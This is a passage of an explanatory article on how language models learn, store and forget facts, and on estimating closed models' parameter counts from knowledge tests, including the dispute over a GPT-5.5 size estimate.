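Wikipedia alone would fit unless it contained more than about 3 bits per word. The combined claim is uncertain. Repetition and predictable facts lower the density of real text, but some articles contain more names, dates and statistics per word than the invented biographies do.

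The calculation also assumes 1,000 exposures to every fact and no other use for the parameters. At 100 exposures, the capacity would fall to 7 billion bits, and the two sources would fit only if they contained less than 0.34 bits per word.

Gemma 3 12B's results on WikiProfile suggest that it stores less than 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, it would have room for 24 billion bits, several times what Wikipedia contains if its text is as dense in information as the biographies. Yet it encoded only 64% of the tested facts, all of which came from the opening text of Wikipedia articles. The test may have missed some weakly stored facts, but a model that had stored all of Wikipedia should have done much better.

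## How the amount and repetition of training data affect what is stored

Gemma 3 12B seems to have had room for facts that it did not store. Whether a model learns a fact also depends on its training text, and "more data" can mean more tokens, more distinct facts or more exposures per fact. A developer who doubles the training text may change only some of these:

| What the developer does | Total tokens | Distinct facts | Exposures per fact |
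|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the same text twice | Double | Same | Double |
| Adds new text about the same facts | Double | Same | Double |
| Adds text about new subjects | Double | More | Same |
| Adds text without such facts, such as computer code | Double | Same | Same |

The first two rows look identical, but new text also varies the wording. Varied wording made facts much easier to recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies.

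### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues were among the first to compare a model's answers with counts from its training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Before counting, they used software to match the names in 2.1 terabytes of text to database entries, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" counted as the same person. The matching took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

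A document can mention both names without answering the question. In a sample of 300 documents for TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough information to answer and another 27% contained some relevant information. A count of 1,000 documents may therefore mean only about 330 exposures to the fact. Counts of documents that mention just one of the two names predict accuracy less well. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, these counts did not correlate with accuracy.

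The count for both names predicted accuracy much better. The open model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase, so five times as much text of the same kind would add only about 7 points. New sources might not help much more, because the five text collections in the study mostly covered the same facts. Their document counts for TriviaQA questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with each other.

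Questions about rare facts were not harder to understand than other questions. People who could see the source page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models that received the right Wikipedia paragraph. The answers could still be harder to memorise, for example because they contain unusual names.

To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They grouped questions into tenfold ranges by number of relevant documents, picked 100 from each range, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had had few, which the first model usually got wrong too.

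This is good evidence that models learned the answers from those documents. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training overall. A third model trained without a random 30% would have shown how much the reduced training mattered. The experiment also compares training on all of a fact's documents with training on none of them, so it does not show how much each additional document helps.

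*NanoKnow* (2026) describes a similar comparison for nanochat, a small model with public training data. The researchers used a language model to check that the documents they counted supported the answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones.

### What popularity measures miss

Searching training text takes a lot of computation even when developers publish the text, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* used a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people discuss that subject online. The correlation between page views and correct answers was about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model. That GPT-3 model correctly answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects.

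The link between a subject's popularity and accuracy was strong for facts that are hard to guess, such as who directed a film. Accuracy on which country a subject belongs to was high but did not rise with popularity, probably because models could often guess the country from the subject's name. A test with many guessable facts will therefore make popularity look less important for storage than it is.

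The number of times a name appears in the training data can also fail to predict a model's performance. *MemoReason* (2026) gave OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training data, 100 documents with questions about them, then replaced the names with invented ones. If exposure to the real names had helped, accuracy should have fallen most for documents with frequent names. The correlation was −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. Because the model could read each document while answering, this tests whether stored knowledge helps with reading, not whether the model can recall it.

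Popularity measures seem to predict recall better for whole topics. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Among 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, model size and the topic's frequency in training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall.

Li found that citation counts and h-index explained only about 35% of the variation in how many of 140 models recognised each of 345 computer scientists. The h-index combines the number of a researcher's papers with how often others cite them. Researchers with few citations were almost always recognised by few models, but some with many citations were too. Only 18% of models recognised the database researcher Dan Suciu, who has about 24,000 citations. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 and developed FlashAttention, a widely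 used method for speeding up language models.

Some of the mismatches came from errors in the citation data. One little-recognised researcher appeared to have 46,000 citations, but they belonged to someone else with the same name. Such errors weaken the measured correlation, so the 35% may somewhat understate how well citations predict recognition. Shared names may also make researchers harder for the models to recognise. The recognition rate was 23% for researchers with common East Asian names and 45% for those with distinctive names.

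For facts about places and institutions, Li compared two measures of popularity. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a subject correlated with recognition at 0.50 across 557 questions. Page views correlated at 0.77, but Li had them for only 78 questions. In a regression that included both, the number of editions added almost no predictive power. Page views probably predict recognition better because they more closely reflect how much people write about the subject in English.

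Even page views describe the subject, not the particular fact. Li's results for names and dates show why this matters:

| Language editions | Questions | Names recalled | Founding or opening years recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 126 | 30% | 26% |
| 6 to 15 | 127 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 73% | 47% |

Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. The last group is small, so the fall from 53% to 47% could be due to chance or a different mix of subjects. The type of subject mattered a great deal. Compared with what would be expected from the number of language editions, models did about 20 points better on the founding years of journals and 31 points worse on those of towns and other places.

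Li attributes the journal result to bibliographies, which repeat journal names and publication years. This explains the result only partly, because a citation gives the year an article was published, not the year the journal began. A town's founding year, by contrast, may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Li concludes that recognition depends on how often text states the specific fact in a form the model can learn. The evidence fits that conclusion, but Li did not count how often the text states each fact.

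### Controlling the number of exposures

Researchers can control how often a model sees a fact by adding invented facts to the training text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), multiple-choice tests showed that models with 360 million parameters learned such facts quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The researchers suggest that learning looks slower in studies of real text because those studies count documents that mention the subject without stating the fact.

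*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports a lower range, with recall rising mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. Models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. The number of exposures needed evidently depends on the model, the surrounding text and the test.

The number of exposures needed to learn a fact also depends on numerical precision. Models trained with 4-bit numbers needed more than models trained with 16-bit numbers. A developer who looks only at average loss could easily miss this. The 4-bit model's loss was about 0.46 bits higher when every fact was weighted equally, but only 0.06 bits higher when facts were weighted by their frequency in training. The gap was smaller because half of the tokens that stated facts belonged to facts seen 256 times, which both models had learned.

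### How a model gains and loses a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked models' knowledge of individual facts during training. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints, inserting the passages into the ordinary training text. The models saw some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps, with about 4 million tokens per step.

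After each exposure, the probability of the correct phrase jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. When the next exposure came soon enough, the gains added up. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger jumps than paraphrasing it, but those gains faded faster, and the two methods ended up at a similar level. This may be one reason removing duplicate documents from training text improves models.

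The model gained about as much from each exposure to a new fact whether it had already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help mainly because models encounter more facts often enough to learn them. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one.

Forgetting followed a regular curve. The share of the gain that remains after *t* further tokens is approximately

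R(*t*) = *a* × log₁₀(τ/*t*)

where *a* is the share lost with each tenfold increase in *t*, and τ is the point at which nothing remains. For paraphrased passages and reworded test sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model had an *a* of 0.23 and a τ of about 87 billion tokens at the middle checkpoint.

Suppose the right answer to a question has a probability of 0.1% before training on the fact. Each exposure doubles the probability, and each of these doublings then fades separately according to the formula. The table shows where the probability settles just before each new exposure:

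| Tokens between exposures | Doublings that remain | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 87 billion | 0 | 0.1% |
| 8.7 billion | 0.8 | 0.17% |
| 0.87 billion | 9.7 | 81% |

In the first row, the model forgets everything it gained from one exposure to the fact before the next. Over 15 trillion tokens, the fact would appear about 172 times and the model would still not have learned it. In the last row, the model would reach 81% after 100 exposures. The number of exposures is therefore a poor guide to what the model stores unless we also know how much other text comes between them.

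The doubling is invented. The 87 billion tokens are an extrapolation, because Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. If forgetting slows after that, models could still accumulate rarer facts. Ye and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this, because their models did well above chance on subjects named only once in the training text, though some of their correct answers may have been educated guesses.

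Batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each training step, also affected forgetting. With batches one-sixteenth the usual size, the estimated number of training tokens before complete forgetting fell from at least 70 billion to between 2 and 9 billion.

### More tokens with the same exposures

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of public web text. They inserted the same book passages, invented biographies and test questions into both datasets, with each item appearing the same number of times in both, between 0 and 256. Models memorised the inserted text less well when the dataset was larger.

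Training on five times as many tokens made the inserted material harder to retain, because the extra text did not repeat it. Additional web text usually repeats some facts already in the dataset, so adding it could improve or reduce retention overall. Wei and colleagues also inserted text at different phases of training and found that models could forget material that did not appear again. Much of their work measures memorised passages, which may behave differently from facts a model can recall when asked a question.

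Repeating a few documents many times does not necessarily improve a model's recall of facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the same documents up to 100 times. Recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model kept getting better at predicting the text for some time. Across the models in the study, recall improved briefly for facts about frequently mentioned subjects and hardly at all for facts about rare ones. The researchers trained the Llama model using an adapter, so repetition may have a different effect in ordinary pretraining, which adjusts all of a model's parameters.

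### Stages of fact learning

Early in training, a model may need to learn how to connect facts with names before it can store many facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and tested them on sentences they had not seen. The models first learned which answers were common, such as which cities often appeared as birthplaces. Their performance then stayed flat before they began to learn details about individual people. This flat period grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

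During this period, the models were learning to use the person's name when predicting an answer. Until they can do this, correcting errors in their answers does little to improve what they store about the name. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models that used the attention patterns of a fully trained one. These patterns determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. The flat period disappeared in the new models.

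Uneven data shortened the flat period, because the models could learn the general skill from people who appeared often. But they then took longer to learn about people who appeared rarely. Starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later gave better results than any fixed mixture the researchers tried. This may partly explain why, in Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work, including several biographies of some people in the training data made facts about others easier to extract.

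Large models probably pass this stage early, which would fit Chang and colleagues' finding that the gain per exposure did not grow after 170 billion tokens. Models can still forget facts later. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, it lost much of its stored information about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop.

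### Thresholds in data mixtures

Sources dense with facts usually make up a small part of the training text. Wikipedia, for example, accounts for less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens. Gu and colleagues used their knapsack comparison to derive a formula for the threshold, the lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact from such a source.

Let *r* be the source's share of the training text and *p* the frequency of one fact within that source. Storing a bit of that fact lowers the average loss by *rp*. Using the same bit of capacity to predict web text lowers it by (1 − *r*) × *D*, where *D* is the benefit on web text alone. The model should store the fact only if

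*rp* > (1 − *r*) × *D*

*D* falls as a model grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. If the loss on web text follows the usual power law, with a part proportional to 1/*M*^α for a model of capacity *M*, then the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues tested how model size affects the rarity of the facts a model can learn, using 10,000 invented people who appeared in the training data at very different frequencies. They predicted that the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact would fall as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.28. They measured an exponent of 1.15, which means that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

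In the main experiments, all the people appeared equally often, so the facts about them passed the threshold together and accuracy rose suddenly. Loss also changed abruptly, so the jump was not solely an effect of counting exact answers. A real source contains both common and rare facts, which would pass the threshold at different points and make the overall rise more gradual.

Longer training helped little below the threshold. As Gu and colleagues reduced the share of biographies, the number of steps needed to reach 40% accuracy grew faster than an exponential curve predicted. In their theory, even an ideally trained model would use its capacity for something other than the biographies, whereas in Chang and colleagues' explanation, the model learns a rare fact and then forgets it. In both, a fact's share of the training text matters more than its total number of exposures, and the *Hubble*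 results do not show which explanation is right.

If learning depends on the share, removing some facts should help a model learn the others. Gu and colleagues tested this with their 410-million-parameter model, which had learned almost nothing below the threshold. When they removed half of the 1.28 million people from the training data and showed the rest more often, the model correctly answered 37% of the questions about the full set. Keeping 56% of the people raised this to 40%, but keeping 62.5% reduced it to nearly zero.

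Stating facts in fewer words can increase the exposures per fact without dropping any people from the training data. Gu and colleagues added compact lines to real Wikipedia biographies, giving only a person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the biographical data at 10% of the training text. When they added enough lines to roughly triple the exposures per fact, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

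## Model size and measured knowledge

Gu and colleagues estimate that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. A test with questions ranging from common to rare facts might therefore show how large a model is as well as how much it knows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and Li designed *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026 and later revised, to estimate those sizes from the models' answers. The usual alternative is to estimate size from a model's price and speed, which can easily be wrong by a factor of two because it requires assumptions about the company's hardware.

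### Seven levels of obscurity

Six reference models determine how obscure each of the 1,400 questions is. A question belongs to the level of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, and each level has 200 questions:

| Level | Reference model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
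| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None of the six | What does the river Bolshaya Khopa flow into? |

Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Such questions are often ambiguous, but some may concern facts that the smaller model happened to learn. Dropping them makes knowledge appear to increase with model size more consistently than it does.

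GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its suggestions ended up on the first two levels, even when the prompt asked for harder questions. The questions on levels 5 to 7 therefore come from Wikidata and from records of computer scientists' publications.

The next table shows the percentage of points that five models earned on each level:

| Model | Parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
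|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 billion | 98 | 99 | 84 | 71 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 56.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 99 | 99 | 90 | 80 | 51 | 21 | 9 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Unknown | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 | 82.6 |

On each level, scores stay low until models reach a certain size, then rise steeply and flatten out near 100%. The rise comes at a different size on each level, so the average across all seven levels goes up fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in size.

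Scores on level 7 are less reliable than those on the other levels. SmolLM2 360M, which has only 362 million parameters, scored 18% on level 7, almost as high as GPT-5.5, but 13% on level 3. It is very unlikely to store more facts about the most obscure subjects than about ordinary ones, so lucky guesses or grading errors probably account for much of its level 7 score.

### From a score to a size

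Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models from 19 companies, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With *N* as the number of parameters in billions, the line is

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ *N*

so each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points. The R² is 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in these models' scores.

The slope largely follows from the choice of reference models. Suppose every model answered exactly the questions that a reference model of its size had answered. A 0.5-billion-parameter model would then get one of the seven levels right, and a 1-trillion-parameter model would get five. The score would rise 57 percentage points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. Reference models spaced differently would give a different slope. The test does show that models from many other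 companies fall close to the same line.

Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern without using reference models. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the accuracy of the details. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, the score rose by 22 to 24 points out of 100 per tenfold increase in size. They fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line because scores must flatten near zero and near 100. Kandpal and colleagues had also found that, within the BLOOM family, accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of size.

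To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for *N*:

*N* = 10^((score − 24.2) / 15.9)

GPT-5.5's score of 82.6 gives an estimate of 10^3.67 billion parameters, or about 4,700 billion. Because the score is in the exponent, a score that is one point too high raises the estimate by 16%, and one that is ten points too high multiplies it by 4.3.

To test the method, Li left out each open model in turn, fitted the line to the others and used it to estimate the missing model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The true size should be within a factor of 3.2 of the estimate 90% of the time, which for GPT-5.5 gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Very few open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the line is mostly an extrapolation at that size.

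### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper estimated GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, and these figures spread widely online. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026) reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems.

One concerned the scoring, which at that time subtracted a full point for each wrong answer. A small model that got 20 of the 200 questions on a hard level right and 180 wrong should therefore have scored −80%. The code changed every negative level score to zero, although according to the paper it did not. Without this floor, the average score of models with under a billion parameters fell from about 5% to −39%, while the average for models with over 500 billion fell only from 57% to 51%.

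The floor had made the line flatter by raising the scores of small models. On a flatter line, each point corresponds to a larger difference in size, which inflates the estimates for the highest-scoring models. Ten more points multiplied a size estimate by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it.

The other problem was the questions. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, with Greenland as the only accepted answer, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and the Antarctic. Another listed Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, although he is best known for his work on databases. This may be why so few models seemed to recognise him despite his many citations. The count is rough because the check relied mainly on shared names. Some flagged questions may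 be clear enough in context, and it would have missed other kinds of error.

After removing the floor and the flagged questions, Sturgeon and Chan got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They did not present this as a better estimate. Removing the floor made the line fit the open models less well, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815, and the corrected method also produced large errors. For Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, the original method gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 0.68 trillion. They concluded that the method is too sensitive to choices like these to give reliable sizes for closed models.

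Li accepted the criticism. In a public reply, he wrote that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days and should have reported a range instead of a single number. He also recalculated GPT-5.5's size under different scoring rules and choices of open models, and got results from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

The revised version repaired many questions and stopped penalising wrong answers. Without a penalty, no level score can be negative, so the floor makes no difference. The table shows how the estimate for GPT-5.5 would change with other penalties:

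| Penalty per wrong answer | Estimate with floor | R² | Estimate without floor | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 trillion | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion | 0.910 |
| 0.25 | 4.1 trillion | 0.936 | 3.0 trillion | 0.931 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 trillion | 0.935 | 2.2 trillion | 0.905 |
| 1 | 4.9 trillion | 0.934 | 1.5 trillion | 0.830 |
| 2 | 4.4 trillion | 0.920 | 1.0 trillion | 0.723 |

A small penalty would fit the open models slightly better than none. Li chose no penalty so that it could not be tuned to reach a desired result. That is reasonable, but it does not make 4.7 trillion more likely to be true than 3.0 trillion. The revised band of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion is wide enough to contain the original 9.7 trillion and reach down to about the 1.5 trillion that Sturgeon and Chan obtained.

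The scoring rule also affects comparisons between closed models, because some guess more readily than others. With no penalty for wrong answers, the estimated size of GPT-4.1 is 2.2 trillion parameters and that of Claude Opus 4.7 is 0.54 trillion. With a one-point penalty, both estimates are 1.2 trillion.

Even the trend in scores within one model family can reverse. In the first version, Claude Opus scored higher with every release from 4 to 4.7, and Li took this as a sign that Anthropic was making the models larger. In the revised results, the score falls from 73.5 for Opus 4.6 to 67.6 for Opus 4.7 and 61.9 for Opus 4.8. Read literally, the line would mean that the model shrank from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 0.24 trillion over two releases. More frequent refusals are a likelier explanation, since a refusal now scores no better than a wrong answer.

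The trend held up much better than the individual estimates. Sturgeon and Chan found that the original slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase barely changed when they used only small models, only large ones, only mixture-of-experts models or only dense models (which use all their parameters for every token).

### Total and active parameters

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the revised analysis, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the number of parameters active for each token explained 41%. Li concludes that models store facts across all their experts, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's results.

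Sturgeon and Chan agree with the conclusion but consider the gap between the two percentages misleading, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and that range is too narrow to explain much of the variation in measured knowledge. They instead compared errors in estimated size, using the first version's results, and found a typical error of a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters.

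A comparison with dense models is more informative. The line that Li fitted to the 52 dense models alone, 24.5 + 15.1 × log₁₀ *N*, gives two predictions for each mixture-of-experts model:

| Model | Total / active parameters | Predicted from total | Predicted from active | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 / 37 billion | 67.2 | 48.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 / 17 billion | 63.7 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
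| Qwen3-Next 80B | 80 / 3 billion | 53.2 | 31.7 | 56.4 |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 300 / 47 billion | 61.9 | 49.7 | 53.8 |

The first three models score slightly higher than a dense model of their total size would, and far higher than one of their active size. ERNIE's score is closer to the prediction from its active size, so total size is not always the better predictor.

On average, mixture-of-experts models scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense models with the same total size. On the trend line for dense models, that gain corresponds to a 40% to 80% increase in size. In Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment, however, the mixture-of-experts design stored about a quarter less knowledge per parameter than the dense design. Both results can be right, because developers have trained their mixture-of-experts models on different data from their dense ones, and many of the dense models are older.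 For the same reason, the controlled experiment is better evidence about the design itself.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different measure: how accurately classifiers applied to a model's internal states separate true statements from false ones. On this measure, two mixture-of-experts models performed more like dense models of their total size than dense models of their active size.

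### Whether newer models know more for their size

Small models have become much better at many tasks. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues called this improvement the "densing law". They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a model from a standard family would need to get the same score. Across 29 open models, they found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

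Li tested whether the same applies to facts by adding each model's release date to the equation. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts as well, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.4 points a month. The table compares the change in Li's test with the change in four other tests, using scores that developers published:

| Test | Open models | R² with size | Change per month at fixed size |
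|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 points |

GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions that require a lot of reasoning. At the rate in the table, scores on it rise by 24 points a year for models of a given size. Scores on Li's test rise by about one point a year, which is the gain that a 17% increase in size would produce. The SimpleQA result is consistent with this but comes from only ten models.

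In the first version, which covered 96 models released between September 2023 and April 2026, the change was −0.10 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to +0.08. Sturgeon and Chan tested whether this result held. They allowed for differences between companies and between model families, left out models that were thinking and the open reference models, and removed the floor. The change stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, or just under five points a year. A modest improvement is therefore possible, but it would be much slower than the densing law would imply.

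They do object to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, since Xiao and colleagues did not design it to describe factual recall. The results show that the law does not extend to obscure facts, but they don't show whether it holds for reasoning. Sturgeon and Chan have separate doubts about the evidence that it does.

The flat trend is based on the answers models give, which are an indirect measure of what they store. If newer models decline to answer more often, they may store more for their size than their scores suggest. The trend is also an average over open models, and the leading closed models may not follow it.

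### Whether facts can be compressed

Li explains the flat trend by arguing that facts, unlike skills, cannot be compressed. A model can learn a general method for adding any numbers, but no method will produce the year a particular museum opened. The model has to store the roughly nine bits in such a date, however good its design or training.

This limits how many facts a model can hold, but a model with a high score need not be large. At nine bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions total about 12,600 bits, which would take up only about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, plus some more to link each answer to the right name. The score indicates size only if the questions are a fair sample of everything the model has learned. A developer could raise a small model's score by training it heavily on Wikidata, without making it larger.

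The limit would also explain the flat trend only if models were close to full. Gemma 3 12B, as its WikiProfile results suggest, seems to have had room for many facts that it did not learn. If that is typical, developers could get more facts into a model of the same size by changing its training text. Some of them apparently have, as large differences between models of similar size show:

| Approximate size | Lower score | Higher score | Sizes implied by the line |
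|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Qwen 2.5 7B, 34.4 | Ministral 8B, 45.9 | 4 and 23 billion |
| 70 billion | Qwen 2.5 72B, 49.7 | Llama 3 70B, 57.0 | 40 and 116 billion |
| 300 billion | ERNIE 4.5 300B, 53.8 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 74.8 | 73 billion and 1.5 trillion |

The 21-point gap in the last row is larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in size. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, also scored 9 points more than the same company's earlier DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion. Z.ai's GLM models scored 66.8 in version 4.5 and 72.3 in version 4.7, both with about 355 billion parameters. But Llama 3.1 8B scored almost 5 points less than Llama 3 8B. The average for all models can stay flat while the scores of individual developers' models rise or fall a lot.

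These gains don't show that any model has stored a fact in fewer bits than it contains. The models may have had better training text or guessed more freely. DeepSeek may also have used distillation, which means training a model on the output of another, usually larger, model. Distillation made little difference in one case, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on output from its much larger R1 scored 57.2, compared with 56.8 for Llama 3.3 70B. But that training was mainly meant to teach reasoning, so distillation aimed at facts might have a larger effect.

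Post-training can lower a score more than better data can raise it. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 58.9, while a version further trained by the company Nex AGI scored 38.4. Both have 671 billion parameters, but the line implies about 150 billion for the first and 8 billion for the second. In the first version of his paper, Li excluded models from the calibration if they refused excessively or post-training had harmed them. The line explained 92% of the variation among the remaining 89 models, but size explained only 76% in the larger set of 96 that he used for the time trend. Outsiders cannot tell whether a closed model would have to be excluded for the same reasons.

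OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 68.0, which would imply that GPT-5.2 is about a third the size of GPT-5. Li suggests instead that the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 are similar in size but learned from different mixtures of data. He compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave about obscure facts. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, as expected of models that share their weights. Successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 did so less than 10% of the time, as unrelated models do. This suggests that OpenAI retrained or substantially changed the models between releases, though some of the comparisons rest on only about a dozen questions. If Li is right, a change of data can alter a size estimate threefold even when the size stays the same.

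Weaker recall may also have contributed, since GPT-5.2 had more recall failures than GPT-5 on WikiProfile.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which calculates a model's minimum size from its memory of popular texts. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the minimum was always below the true size, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. The lowest figure was for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters and a calculated minimum of 111 billion. Its score on Li's test implies about 300 billion, so either method would lead an outsider to think the model much smaller than it is.
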